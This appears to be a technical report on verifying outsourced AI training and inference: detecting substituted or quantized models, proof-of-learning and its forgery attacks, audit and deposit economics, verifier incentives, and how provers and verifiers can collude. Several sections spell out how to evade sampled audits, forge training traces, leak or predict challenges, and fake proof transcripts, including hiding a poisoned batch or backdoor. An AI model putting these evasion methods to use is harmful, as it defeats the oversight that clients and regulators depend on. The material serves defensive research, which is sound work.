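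More than 98 percent of tokens match between honest machines, and rounding should cause mismatches only when two totals are very close. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest machines produce. The researchers also built a version that compares compressed activations, for which the provider sends a few extra bytes with the text. They tested both with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent:

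| Change by the provider | Tokens needed, text only | Tokens needed, activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | about 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Stored intermediate values rounded to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | cannot detect |
| Temperature (the strength of the noise) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | up to a few thousand | cannot detect |

The text-only figures come mainly from two 8-billion-parameter models. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the averaged score could not reliably detect the temperature change when the honest machines included different types of GPU. Giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this. Even when run honestly, one common software package produced differences as large as those from 8-bit rounding, so the researchers left it out of their main results. A client has to decide which differences to accept before setting a threshold.

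Without the shared seed, a verifier can only measure how likely the text is under the correct model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting the temperature of a 4-bit model until its text was, on average, as likely as the correct model's.

The number of tokens needed to detect a cheat also determines whether a random sample can catch it. Detecting a 4-bit model takes a few hundred tokens, which fit in one answer, so the client can catch a provider that uses one only occasionally, as long as the sample includes one of those answers. Detecting 8-bit intermediate values from the text takes several answers. A provider that used them for one request in 100 would probably escape detection, because the honest answers in the sample would dilute the evidence.

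This method can also find honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues point to a bug at Anthropic that stopped its servers from picking the most likely token and went unnoticed for weeks. If a model's weights are public, a client can check its outputs now without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero, so there is no noise to reproduce.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Training has no similar shortcut because each step needs the weights from the step before, so the verifier has to re-run segments from saved states. The first well-known scheme for doing this had serious weaknesses.

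Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021, originally to show that someone who claims to own a model did the work of training it. The prover saves checkpoints during training and lists the data used between them. The verifier re-runs the segments between checkpoints in which the weights changed most, and accepts each segment if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Jia and colleagues expected forging such a record to take at least as much work as training the model.

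In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed that forgery could take much less computation. They invented the checkpoints and then altered the training examples slightly, so that a re-run from one false checkpoint landed near the next. The next year Fang and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, published attacks that needed even less computation. If a forger makes each update very small, any re-run ends close to where it started and falls within the tolerance. The forger can also include a few genuine large updates, knowing that the verifier checks the largest ones.

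A client can prevent some of this by setting the data, the order of the batches and the learning rate in advance, and by choosing at random which segments to re-check. The problem with the tolerance is harder to solve. Proof-of-learning measures the distance between two sets of weights as a single number, so a prover can use the whole tolerance on the few weights that matter to it.

*OVIG* tests how much this allows. Its developers pushed each training update towards a chosen wrong answer by as much as the distance check would accept. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, the attack never succeeded when the verifier re-ran one step at a time, but it succeeded 31 percent of the time with segments of 400 steps and every time with segments of 2,000. On an image classifier, it succeeded 60 percent of the time even with single steps. The developers built this version of proof-of-learning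 themselves, as a rival to their own system, but the results are consistent with the earlier attacks.

### OVIG

OVIG replaces the single distance with a comparison of gradients, the numbers the optimiser uses to update each weight. The prover saves its state at regular intervals, and every member of the committee re-runs the same randomly chosen intervals. Each member then computes the gradients twice on the same batch of data, once with its own final weights and once with the prover's.

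The differences must stay below a threshold at every percentile, as in TAO, so the prover can't concentrate the permitted difference in a few weights. The developers set the thresholds by running honest training on ten types of GPU and multiplying the differences by three. At most 1.1 percent of honest intervals failed, even when they reused thresholds from a different dataset or GPU.

They then tested several ways of cheating on four models. In the mildest cases, the prover left out a tenth of each batch or, for the language models, changed a single token of the input. In others, it reused old gradients or trained at lower precision. OVIG rejected every altered interval, and with single-step intervals the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the thresholds.

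The developers also gave the attacker an easier target than in the TAO experiments: making the model's second choice win on the 100 test examples where its top two choices were closest. Without a check, manipulating 100 steps changed Qwen3-4B's answer on 86 percent of the examples. When the attacker had to stay within the thresholds, no answers changed, and the typical push covered about one 70,000th of the distance needed to change an answer. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, 10,000 steps would still cover well under 1 percent of it. This is some reassurance against a prover that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step, at least for this attack.

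However, the zero success rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. In the tests of ordinary cheating, the developers checked all 1,000 intervals in each trace. They recommend opening 5 or 10 percent of intervals in practice, so an attacker who alters a single interval would escape detection 95 or 90 percent of the time. OVIG also doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's saved averages.

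The system also depends on assumptions about people. A majority of the committee and whoever sets the thresholds must be honest. The prover must keep its saved states available, and the client must be willing to show its training data to the committee. The developers also assume that everyone involved wants to make money, an assumption that doesn't cover the employee who plants a backdoor for other reasons.

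In their cost estimate, with a committee of five and intervals of 2,000 steps, opening 5 percent of a million-step run adds 14.3 percent to the computation. Five members who each re-ran 5 percent of the steps would normally add 25 percent, so either re-running is faster than training or the estimate leaves out some of their work. Storage comes to only 46 gigabytes because the run trains a single matrix of 25 million weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which needs 96 gigabytes per saved state, the same 500 intervals would take about 48 terabytes.

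The 10,000-step job would need shorter intervals, because one interval of 2,000 steps is a fifth of the run. With 100 intervals of 100 steps each, the prover stores 9.7 terabytes and the committee opens five intervals. A prover who skips three quarters of the work then escapes detection about once in 1,400 attempts. If all five members re-run the five intervals, their work costs 20,000 dollars, as much as an honest prover's profit. A client could re-run the same intervals itself for 4,000 dollars and wouldn't have to trust a committee.

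## Setting rewards, deposits and audit rates

A client that re-checks only part of a job will sometimes miss a false result. Payments can make up for this. If a prover stands to lose more by cheating than it saves, even a modest chance of detection can keep it honest, as long as it cares only about money.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose the client pays a fee F for a job that costs C to do honestly. The prover hands over a deposit D before starting and gets it back unless the client shows that the prover cheated. The client audits the job with probability q, and an audit exposes a false result with probability d. Cheating saves the prover s.

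An honest prover makes a profit of F - C. A cheating prover adds s to that, but with probability qd it loses both the fee and the deposit. Its expected profit is:

F - C + s - qd(F + D)

Cheating therefore gains nothing if:

qd(F + D) ≥ s

In the fine-tuning example, F is 100,000 dollars and s is 60,000. If the client re-runs 5 percent of its jobs in full, and a re-run always exposes the cheat, the fee and deposit must add up to at least 1,200,000 dollars. The deposit must then be at least 1,100,000. Other audit rates give these figures:

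| Share of jobs re-run in full | Average cost of audits per job | Smallest deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $48,000 | none |
| 25% | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| 10% | $8,000 | $500,000 |
| 5% | $4,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 1% | $800 | $5,900,000 |

The client gets more for its money by checking a little of every job. If the prover keeps 20 checkpoints, re-running one randomly chosen segment of each job also costs 4,000 dollars. A prover who skips 15 of the 20 segments then has a 75 percent chance of losing its fee. It expects to lose 75,000 dollars and saves only 60,000, so the client needs no deposit. Skipping fewer segments doesn't help, because a prover who skips a share x of the job saves 80,000x dollars and expects to lose 100,000x.

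If the prover can open any state, re-running one random step has the same effect and costs 8 dollars. A prover that skips three quarters of the job would expect a profit of 5,000 dollars instead of 20,000. Re-running five random steps would cost 40 dollars, and the prover would then expect to lose nearly 20,000.

All of this requires the client to hold back the fee until it has finished checking. A client that pays in advance needs a deposit from the prover at least as large as the fee to get the same protection. Auditing whole jobs makes sense mainly when the prover keeps no trace to sample from, or when each job is a single answer that takes little compute.

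### Provers who cannot post the deposit

A deposit of 1,100,000 dollars is 55 times the honest profit on the job. If the prover borrows the money at 10 percent a year, tying it up for a month costs about 9,200 dollars, nearly half that profit. A prover with a dozen such jobs at once would need 13.2 million dollars in deposits. Only large companies could afford this, which leaves the client with fewer independent provers to choose from.

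Future business can partly replace a deposit. A prover that expects 55 more jobs from the same client, at a profit of $20,000 each, has about as much to lose from a ban as from forfeiting the deposit. But a ban does little to deter a company that is about to close or can return under a new name.

Large deposits also make false alarms more dangerous. Suppose 5 percent of jobs are audited, and audits wrongly fail honest provers 1 percent of the time. An honest prover then loses 600 dollars per job on average, which it could cover by raising its price. But it loses the money 1.2 million dollars at a time, about once in 2,000 jobs, and a small company might not survive a loss that large.

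Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, criticise schemes that combine rare checks with large deposits. An infinite penalty would deter any cheat, but nobody could post it. Their scheme for checking training can work without a penalty. The verifier re-runs randomly chosen stages, and a prover caught cheating goes unpaid. The number of stages to check grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages in the run. For 10,000 steps and the running example's prices, their theorem shows that it is enough for a trusted verifier to check 19 steps, at a cost of 152 dollars. Fewer checks can also be enough, as the calculation with a single step shows.

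### Gains from outside the contract

The deterrence condition uses the amount that cheating saves, which the client can estimate from the price of computing, but the client can't estimate what a backdoor is worth to somebody else. Teutsch and Reitwießner concede that no penalty scheme can deter every attack of this kind, because the system can't measure the effects of a false result outside it. They give the example of a computation that decides who receives 1,000 ether, Ethereum's currency. If the prover's deposit is only 10 ether, the party who expects to lose the payout could take the job and submit a wrong answer just to cause a delay. They leave the client to set a suitable deposit.

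The condition also changes slightly, because a prover who skips work saves money even if the client finds out, while a saboteur gains only if the false result survives. Alves and colleagues use this second form for their inference service. If a false answer is worth G, the operator's deposit is S and the chance of a challenge is π, cheating has a negative expected value when:

(1 - π)G < πS

They conclude that cheating is irrational at any reasonable challenge probability, but they recommend the service for settling prediction markets and running trading bots, where a false answer can be worth far more than the fee for producing it. If a false answer would earn the cheater $5 million and the chance of a challenge is 1 percent, the deposit would have to exceed $495 million to make cheating unprofitable.

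Sampling requires a larger penalty when the false part is small. If a sample of 100 steps has only a 1 percent chance of including a single poisoned batch, and the backdoor is worth $1 million to the attacker, the penalty would have to exceed $99 million. The penalty would also come out of the company's deposit, so it would deter the employee who planted the backdoor only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to supervise its staff. If safety or a lot of money depends on a result, the client should check it in full and not rely on the deposit.

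### The verifier's dilemma

A client that can't do the checking itself has to hire a verifier, who also wants to make money. If the client offers the verifier the prover's whole deposit of 1,100,000 dollars for exposing a cheat, and nothing otherwise, and a full re-run costs the verifier 80,000 dollars, then checking pays only if at least 7.3 percent of jobs are false. This creates the verifier's dilemma: if the deposit deters all cheating, the verifier never earns anything and stops checking, and provers can then cheat safely until verifiers return.

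In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only equilibrium in this example is mixed, meaning that both sides choose their actions at random. The verifier checks 5 percent of jobs, a rate at which provers do equally well by being honest or cheating. Provers cheat on 7.3 percent of jobs, which leaves the verifier indifferent between checking and not checking. About 6.9 percent of all results are then false and go unnoticed.

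A flat fee for each check gives the verifier no reason to do the check, because it can report success without looking and still collect the fee. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that this problem is general. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the prover and all the verifiers were honest. Every check would then end in "success". A verifier who reported "success" without checking would receive the same payment and save the cost of the check, so it would rather not check, and honesty can't be an equilibrium.

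Zhao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for any number of verifiers, provided that checking costs something and that the verifiers report only whether the result passed. In their simulations, even when a substantial share of provers cheat, a verifier may earn the most by checking some stages, but fewer than the rules require. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a mechanism must ensure that there are errors to find or require verifiers to report something they can't guess.

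### TrueBit's forced errors

TrueBit, the system that Teutsch and Reitwießner built around their verification game, deliberately makes the prover submit a wrong result some of the time. The prover prepares a correct result and an incorrect one, and commits to a hash of each. A lottery then decides which one the prover must submit, using a secret number that the prover committed to earlier and the hash of the next Ethereum block. The prover can't predict the outcome when it commits to its results, and verifiers don't learn it until they have decided whether to object.

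On average, the prover must submit an incorrect result for one in 1,000 tasks, chosen by lottery. A verifier who challenges that result wins a jackpot. The prover then reveals the correct result, so the client still receives it.

Since a verifier finds a forced error only once in 1,000 checks, the jackpot has to cover the cost of 1,000 checks. If each check is a full re-run of the fine-tuning job, the jackpot must be at least 80 million dollars. If each check covers five sampled steps and costs 40 dollars, 40,000 dollars is enough. These figures assume that only one verifier wins the jackpot. Two verifiers who object to the same forced error each receive half, so a verifier who expects another to object needs a jackpot twice as large.

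TrueBit pays jackpots from a pool and limits each one to a third of it, so an $80 million jackpot would require a pool of $240 million. Clients fill the pool through a tax on each task, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000 percent of the task's cost. For the fine-tuning run, the tax would add $400,000 to $4 million to the price of the job. They expect that the right rate will have to be found partly by experiment.

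The 40,000-dollar jackpot is far more practical, but it works only if sampling can find the planted error. In TrueBit, the incorrect result can be a random hash, because verifiers re-run the whole task and see that it doesn't match. A verifier who opens only five steps needs a complete false trace to inspect. If that trace skips 7,500 steps, five draws will expose it 99.9 percent of the time. If it contains a single poisoned batch, five draws will find it about once in 2,000 attempts, so verifiers won't bother to look. A cheap jackpot therefore pays for checks that catch lazy provers but not the employee with the backdoor.

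Jackpots also make a verifier's income erratic. A verifier that performs 1,000 checks has a 37 percent chance of winning nothing. In that case, it would lose 40,000 dollars if it checked sampled steps, or 80 million dollars if it did full re-runs.

Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, consider this unpredictability the main weakness of the design. They propose dropping the jackpots, having at least two randomly chosen provers run every task, and paying each a steady fee. People often prefer a reliable income to a larger but riskier one, so the change might attract more participants, but it also brings back the cost of a second full run. Koch and Reitwießner admit that only experience with working systems could show which version is better.

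### Planting flags inside a training run

Zhao and colleagues have the prover plant flags in every job for the verifier to find, so the prizes can be much smaller. The prover trains most stages with the normal random seed, which determines the order of the training data. The flags are a secret, randomly chosen minority of stages that it trains with one of two alternative seeds. They don't harm the training, because a different random order is just as valid. The prover commits to the list of flags along with its trace.

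When a verifier re-runs a flagged stage with the normal seed, its result differs from the prover's. It then re-runs the stage with one of the two alternative seeds. If the results match, it reports the type of flag that corresponds to that seed, and otherwise it reports the other type. It earns a reward for each correctly identified flag and pays a penalty of twice that amount for a wrong report. There are two types of flag because, with only one, the verifier could report a flag after any mismatch without doing the second re-run.

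In the experiments, a fifth of the stages were flags. If each training step is a stage, the formula sets the reward for each flag at just over 88 dollars. A verifier then earns an average of 17.60 dollars per step and spends less than 10 dollars re-running it. A verifier that skips the work and always reports "normal" would pay a penalty of 176 dollars on one step in five. Checking is therefore profitable even if no prover cheats, which is the case where the usual bounty fails. With these numbers, the guarantee holds if at most about 3 percent of provers are dishonest.

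A dishonest prover can hide a skipped step by listing it as a flag of the first type. When the verifier finds that the normal seed doesn't match, it tries one alternative at random, sees that it doesn't match either, and reports the other type. This report agrees with the prover's list half of the time. Each check of a skipped step therefore has only a one-half chance of exposing it, and the verifier needs to sample 15 steps instead of five for a 99.9 percent chance of catching a prover who skipped 7,500.

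When a verifier's report doesn't match the list, either could be wrong, so Zhao and colleagues assign five verifiers to the same steps and go by the majority. At 15 steps each, the five would earn about $1,320 for the fine-tuning job. This is a small fraction of TrueBit's tax, but the scheme needs three of the five verifiers to be honest, while TrueBit needs only one. The tests used programmed attacks and small image classifiers on a single computer, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond to the payments.

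### Letting the protocol order the audits

*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes a protocol designed at the company Hyperbolic Labs for networks that serve AI models. The protocol assigns verifiers instead of relying on volunteers. It sends each request to a randomly chosen server and then, with a fixed probability, to a second random server that hasn't seen the first answer. If the answers match, both servers receive the normal payment. If they differ, the other servers in the network vote on who cheated, and the cheat pays a penalty.

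This avoids the impossibility theorem because the second server has to hand in an answer of its own. It can't earn its payment by writing "success". Zhang and Wang prove that honesty is the only equilibrium in which nobody acts at random, provided that the audit rate p satisfies:

p > C / ((1 - r)(R + S))

Here C is the cost of computing the answer, R the payment for it, S the penalty, and r the share of the network that one party controls. This is the deterrence condition again, since a server that cheats saves the whole cost C, and an audit catches it unless the second server belongs to the same party.

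In Zhang and Wang's example, the payment is 1.2 times the cost, the penalty is 150 times the cost, and the attacker controls 10 percent of the network. An audit rate of 0.735 percent is enough. They compare this with a system of voluntary challengers, in which 0.98 percent of answers would be false and undetected. Their protocol improves on that system with little extra checking, since the challengers would already check about 0.66 percent of answers. But the challengers would check only because there was fraud to find, while the protocol fixes the audit rate in advance and pays for every audit.

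The large penalty suits small jobs. It comes to $1.50 for an answer that costs one cent to produce, but $12 million for the fine-tuning run.

Zhang and Wang's claim that honesty is the only equilibrium depends on the assumption that two servers who haven't colluded never give matching answers unless both are honest. AI servers could easily violate this assumption. Zhang and Wang's example of cheating is a server that replaces Llama-2-70B with the smaller 13B version. To make honest answers comparable, their system gives both servers the same random seed and uses arithmetic that produces identical results. Two servers that independently switch to the 13B model would therefore return the same answer, and the protocol would accept it. Neither would gain by returning to the larger model, because a server that did so would do more work for only the normal payment. Cheating is also stable if enough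 servers expect the others to use the 13B model.

### Paying the prover who breaks ranks

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) proposes the Minimal Refereed Mechanism, which adds payments to refereed delegation so that a prover earns more by contradicting a dishonest partner than by agreeing with it. The two provers privately commit to their results and traces. If the commitments match, each prover receives its costs plus a profit. If they differ, the winner of the dispute receives about twice the normal payment and the loser gets nothing.

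For the fine-tuning job, each prover would receive 100,000 dollars if they agree, and a lone winner would receive 200,000. The table shows one prover's profit, leaving out the small cost of a dispute:

| | The other prover is honest | The other prover stops after 2,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Runs all 10,000 steps | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Stops after 2,500 steps | -$20,000 | $80,000 |

If both provers stop early, each makes 80,000 dollars, but either could make 120,000 dollars by finishing the run and exposing the other. Their agreement to cheat therefore won't hold. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects do best as a pair if both stay silent, but each gains by confessing.

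Kong and colleagues prove that both provers compute the job honestly in every equilibrium, even if the referee's verdict is arbitrary when both are dishonest. The provers don't have to post deposits, and the client pays 200,000 dollars whether or not they agree. The verifier's dilemma doesn't arise, because when the provers are honest, the client only has to compare two short commitments.

The proof assumes that the provers can talk to each other but can't make binding promises. If each could commit to paying the other for its silence, exposing a partner might no longer be profitable. The client also has to pay for every job twice. Kong and colleagues suggest that a client with many jobs could assign a second prover to only a few of them, which would cut the overhead nearly in half. But a prover who thinks it is probably working alone has less reason to fear being caught, so the client would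 need larger penalties, as it does when it audits a few jobs itself.

The mechanisms differ greatly in what they would add to the price of the fine-tuning run:

| Mechanism | Extra payment | Main assumption | Claimed result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced errors, with full re-runs | tax of $400,000 to $4 million | verifiers trust that jackpots will cover their costs | somebody checks almost every task | Teutsch and Reitwießner |
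| Planted flags | about $1,320 | most verifiers are honest and few provers cheat | honesty is an equilibrium | Zhao and colleagues |
| Proof of Sampling | about $700 on average, with a $12 million penalty | servers that cheat separately never match | honesty is the only pure equilibrium | Zhang and Wang |
| Minimal Refereed Mechanism | $100,000 | provers can't make binding side deals | every equilibrium is honest | Kong and colleagues |

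Planted flags look like the best value against a lazy prover because they don't need a large pool or a large deposit. The Minimal Refereed Mechanism costs far more, but it would also expose a single poisoned batch if the other prover is honest, as would Verde.

### Paying for a true answer with a scoring rule

A client can sometimes set payments so that the prover's expected payment is highest for the correct answer, without finding out whether the prover cheated. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) introduced this idea. The client sets aside a budget and pays the prover some part of it, depending on what the prover says and on the client's own random choices.

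The method borrows from weather forecasting. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the probability they gave and what then happened. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) defines a rule as strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities always gives a higher expected score than reporting any others. A well-known example is Brier's rule. In a simple version for yes-or-no events, a forecaster who reports a probability p receives 1 - (1 - p)^2 if the event happens and 1 - p^2 if it doesn't. If the true probability is t, the expected payment is:

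1 - t + t^2 - (p - t)^2

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals t.

To apply the scoring rule to a computation, the client turns the answer into a probability. Suppose it wants to know how many of a million documents meet a condition that a program can test. The prover reports a share, and the client runs the test on one randomly chosen document. The chance that this document meets the condition equals the true share, so the prover earns the most, on average, by reporting the true share. Azar and Micali show that a single message from the prover is enough for every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each solution is easy to check.

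An exact count earns the prover very little more than an estimate. Suppose 300,000 of the million documents meet the condition and the largest possible payment is 100,000 dollars. A prover that tests every document expects to receive 79,000 dollars. If it instead tests a random 10,000 and reports the share that meet the condition, it expects only 2.10 dollars less and does 99 percent less work. If the full count costs 80,000 dollars to compute, the client would have to raise the maximum payment to about 3.8 billion dollars to make the full count worthwhile for the prover.

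Kong and colleagues make the same objection in general terms. Azar and Micali's analysis assumes that the prover gets the exact answer without effort, but in practice exactness can take a lot of work. A rational proof is therefore useful when the prover already knows the answer, or when an estimate will do. It is a poor fit for a fine-tuning run, because doing the work honestly costs 80,000 dollars. The client also can't use the result to convince anyone else, since testing one document gives almost no evidence about the other 999,999.

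### Whether verifiers check in practice

The verifier's dilemma has already arisen in live systems. Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and they are supposed to check one another's blocks without pay. A miner who checks a new block falls behind those who start on the next one immediately. On 4 July 2015 the network split into competing versions of the record. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute the split to the verifier's dilemma, and they describe denial-of-service attacks on Ethereum in 2016 as a related problem.

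The Bitcoin case is especially worrying for paid verification because miners had their own money at stake. A miner who builds on an invalid block wastes its work and loses the reward for the next block. Checking a block also took far less computation than re-running a training job. Verifiers of AI computations would have a stronger reason to skip their work and, in most designs, less to lose from missing an error.

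On an optimistic rollup, people who would lose money from a false result have the clearest reason to check it. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider letting each interested party bring its own verifier, but note that this doesn't protect people who rely on the result later, since they may not know about the computation until the challenge period has ended.

The number of successful challenges is a poor measure of how well a system works. A year without any could mean that every result was honest or that nobody checked. In the earlier example, where provers cheat on 7.3 percent of jobs and the verifier checks 5 percent, the verifier would catch about four cheats in 1,000 jobs and miss 69. An observer who saw only the four might conclude that fraud was rare and that the verifier had caught it all.

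Planted errors give a better measure of the detection rate, because the operator knows how many there were. If verifiers find 40 out of 50, they are probably catching about 80 percent of errors of that kind. That rate would not apply to errors that are harder to find, such as a single poisoned batch.

Agreement between verifiers can be misleading in the same way. Five identical reports may come from five checks, or from one check and four copies. Paying verifiers for agreeing with the majority encourages copying, because a verifier who copies earns as much as one who checks, without doing the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore have verifiers commit to their reports before anyone reveals one, and Zhang and Wang keep the answers hidden until every server has finished.

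Hiding the reports doesn't stop verifiers from exchanging them privately. Koch and Reitwießner try to make this risky by requiring more than the answer. Each prover has to build a Merkle tree that combines every state of its run with its own secret. A prover that skips the work therefore has to give its secret to a partner who builds the tree for it, or get every state from the partner and build the tree itself. Anyone who learns the secret can claim half of the copier's deposit, and sending the states would mean transferring 960 terabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. But a company that runs both accounts has no reason to claim its own deposit, so it can do the work once and collect two payments.

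## How a prover and a verifier can fake a valid proof together

Interactive proofs protect a verifier from a dishonest prover, but they don't protect anyone who relies on the verifier's report. Suppose a regulator relies on a verifier hired by the prover to check whether a fine-tuned model came from the agreed training run. The prover can bribe the verifier to report that the run passed.

A regulator may not be able to rely on a record of the check, even one that includes the prover's claims, the verifier's challenges and the prover's responses. Thaler explains that the transcript of an interactive proof is good evidence only if the prover didn't know each challenge when it sent the message before it, and no one can tell from the transcript whether it did. This differs from a written mathematical proof, which its first reader can pass on because it convinces anyone who can follow it.

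### Leaked challenges

In the earlier example of Freivalds' test, the true product was [[19,22],[43,50]]. A prover who knows beforehand that the verifier will use r = (1,1) can claim [[20,21],[43,50]] instead, with one entry too high by one and its neighbour too low by one. The verifier computes Br = (11,15) and A(Br) = (41,93). The false matrix also gives Cr = (41,93), so the verifier accepts it, and a regulator who repeats the arithmetic will find no mistake.

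The vector (1,1) might look suspicious, but any other vector works too. For r = (3,7), the prover can claim [[26,19],[43,50]], and both sides equal (9,75).

The leak also saves the prover nearly all its work. For two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, the prover can compute A(Br) just as the verifier would, invent the first 9,999 columns of C, and choose the last column so that Cr equals A(Br). That takes about 3 x 10^8 multiplications instead of 10^12.

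In sum-check, a prover can use a single leaked challenge to pass off a false answer, even if the protocol has 30 rounds. In the earlier example, the prover falsely claimed that a sum was 18 when it was 17, and the verifier caught it. If the prover knows that the first challenge will be 7, it can send the polynomial 36X + 92. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 are 92 and 27, which add up to 18 as required. Its value at 7 is 41, the same as the true polynomial's, so the prover can answer honestly from then on and pass every later check.

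Sampled audits fail in the same way. If the verifier tells the prover which five training steps it will re-run, the prover can run the first 2,500 steps plus those five and invent the other states. This adds at most $40 to the prover's costs, and it escapes detection every time instead of once in 1,000 times. The employee with the backdoor can poison any batch except the ones used in those five steps.

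The verifier can collude without sending the prover a message by drawing its challenges from a random number generator that the prover can predict, such as one seeded with the date. If anyone notices, this will look like careless programming.

### Challenges from a public source

One remedy is to take the choice of challenge away from the verifier. Kaltofen, in *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* (2026), suggests a server that hands out random bits. An AI system would commit to part of its proof, receive the bits and continue, and a verifier could later check the time stamps. The regulator then has to trust the server's operator, who could reveal the bits early or backdate a commitment.

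A public randomness beacon publishes random values to everyone at once. Ideally, nobody can predict or influence these values, but *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) warns that a compromised beacon may generate them in advance. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) adds that users have no guarantee a value is fresh if the whole committee behind a beacon is corrupt. Both papers address this with quantum devices whose output others can certify as random, but the first says a rigorous design for such a beacon still needs research.

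Participants can also generate a random number together. Each commits to a number, they all reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the challenge. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) uses a two-party version to pick a verifier from a list. This version protects the client and the contractor from each other, but if they cooperate, they can agree in advance on numbers that give any sum they want.

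With more participants, the last one to reveal has an advantage, as *Towards Privacy-assured and Lightweight On-chain Auditing of Decentralized Storage* (2020) notes. It sees everyone else's numbers first and can withhold its own if it dislikes the result. Suppose the rules leave withheld numbers out of the sum, and the prover controls the last ten participants to reveal. The prover can then choose among 1,024 sums by deciding which of the ten reveal. Each sum selects a different sample of five steps, and each sample has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing all 7,500 skipped steps. The prover therefore has a 63 percent chance of finding a sum that lets it escape detection.

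One fix is to pass the sum through a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a fixed time no matter how many processors work on it, but whose result anyone can check quickly. If the calculation can't finish before the deadline for revealing, the last participant has to decide whether to reveal before it knows the outcome.

Even a perfect beacon protects the regulator only if the prover commits to its record before the beacon value is public. In the protocol of Xia and colleagues, the verifier acknowledges the sealed record and then takes the next beacon value. A colluding verifier could wait until the value is public, help the prover build a trace to suit it, and backdate the acknowledgement. So the prover needs to post its commitment somewhere the verifier can't alter, such as a public blockchain.

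Challenges that arrive too early can help the colluders. *Reverse Fingerprinting* (2019), a scheme for auditing stored data, rules out public randomness because the auditor could read the values, work out the expected answers and pass them to the storage provider.

The prover can also post a commitment, look at the beacon value, and start over if the sample would expose it. If the beacon publishes a value every minute, a prover who skipped three quarters of the steps would need about 17 hours, on average, to get a sample of five steps that includes none of the skipped ones. The verifier would then show the regulator only the successful attempt. To prevent this, the regulator has to know in advance which commitment counts and treat an abandoned attempt as a failure.

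Even when the challenges are public, the verifier can report five matches without re-running anything. But if the prover has to keep its states, the regulator can re-run the same five steps for $40 and catch them both.

### Staged transcripts

A prover and verifier can also write the whole record after the fact, choosing the questions to fit the answers. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, allow this by definition. The verifier must be able to produce, on its own, a record that nobody can distinguish from a real one, so it learns nothing from the real exchange except that the claim is true.

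In a standard example, the prover claims to know a route through a network of points and lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. In each round, the prover makes a copy of the network with the points renamed at random, records which pairs of points are joined by a line in a table, and puts each entry in its own locked box. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the prover opens every box and reveals how the points were renamed, so the verifier can check that the copy matches the original. On tails, the prover opens only the boxes for the lines along the route.

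A prover who doesn't know a route can prepare for heads by locking up a genuine copy of the network, or for tails by locking up a simple ring, but not for both, so it passes 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. A verifier who writes down the 20 coin tosses first can prepare the right boxes for each one. It can then produce, without any prover, a record that passes every round, even if the network contains no such route.

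Basic sum-check wasn't designed to be zero-knowledge, but its transcripts are just as easy to fake. To "prove" that the sum is 18, a forger first picks the challenges 7 and 9, computes g(7,9) = 80, and uses the constant 80 as the second message. That message's values at 0 and 1 add up to 160, which is 59 modulo 101. The first message must therefore equal 59 at 7, and its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 18 modulo 101. The polynomial 31X + 44 meets both conditions. Even for a sum of a billion terms, the forger can fake a proof of any total by evaluating g once.

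Some cryptographers want records that convince only the intended recipient. *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*, by Damgård, Haagh and colleagues, discusses off-the-record messaging, which leaves nothing that could later convince a third party of what somebody sent. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, by Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996), introduced proofs that convince only the verifier the prover has chosen. In a typical construction, the prover shows that either its claim is true or it knows the verifier's secret key. A verifier who has kept the key secret can conclude that the claim is true, but an outsider can't, because the verifier could have used the key to write the proof.

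An AI company might like proofs that convince only a chosen verifier, since a client could check a confidential model without being able to pass usable evidence to a competitor. But a regulator who gets such a proof second-hand learns nothing from it, so the regulator has to be the chosen verifier itself. If the verifier shares its key with the prover, the prover can fake a valid proof of any claim.

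In *Reverse Fingerprinting*, the parties sign their messages and keep logs, which protects an honest party from false accusations. If the auditor and the data's owner later lie about what they asked the storage provider, the provider can produce the question it received. Signatures don't prevent collusion between a prover and verifier, who can sign a staged record as easily as a real one.

### Proofs that anyone can check

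The Fiat-Shamir method makes staging an exchange much harder because each challenge has to be the hash of the messages before it. A forger who picks the challenge first must then find messages that hash to it. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains that anyone can inspect the finished proof. The regulator can therefore run the check itself and ignore the verifier's report.

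The regulator still has to trust the hash function and its own copy of the checking software, and confirm that the proof is for the right circuit, weights and dataset.

A prover that computes its own challenges can also retry in private, sometimes at little cost. Thaler considers an error of 2^-60 acceptable in some settings with a live verifier, but he cites a 2020 cost of $45,000 for almost 2^64 evaluations of one common hash function. At that rate, 2^60 attempts would cost about $3,000 if each attempt takes one hash, which is worthwhile for a prover who stands to save $60,000.

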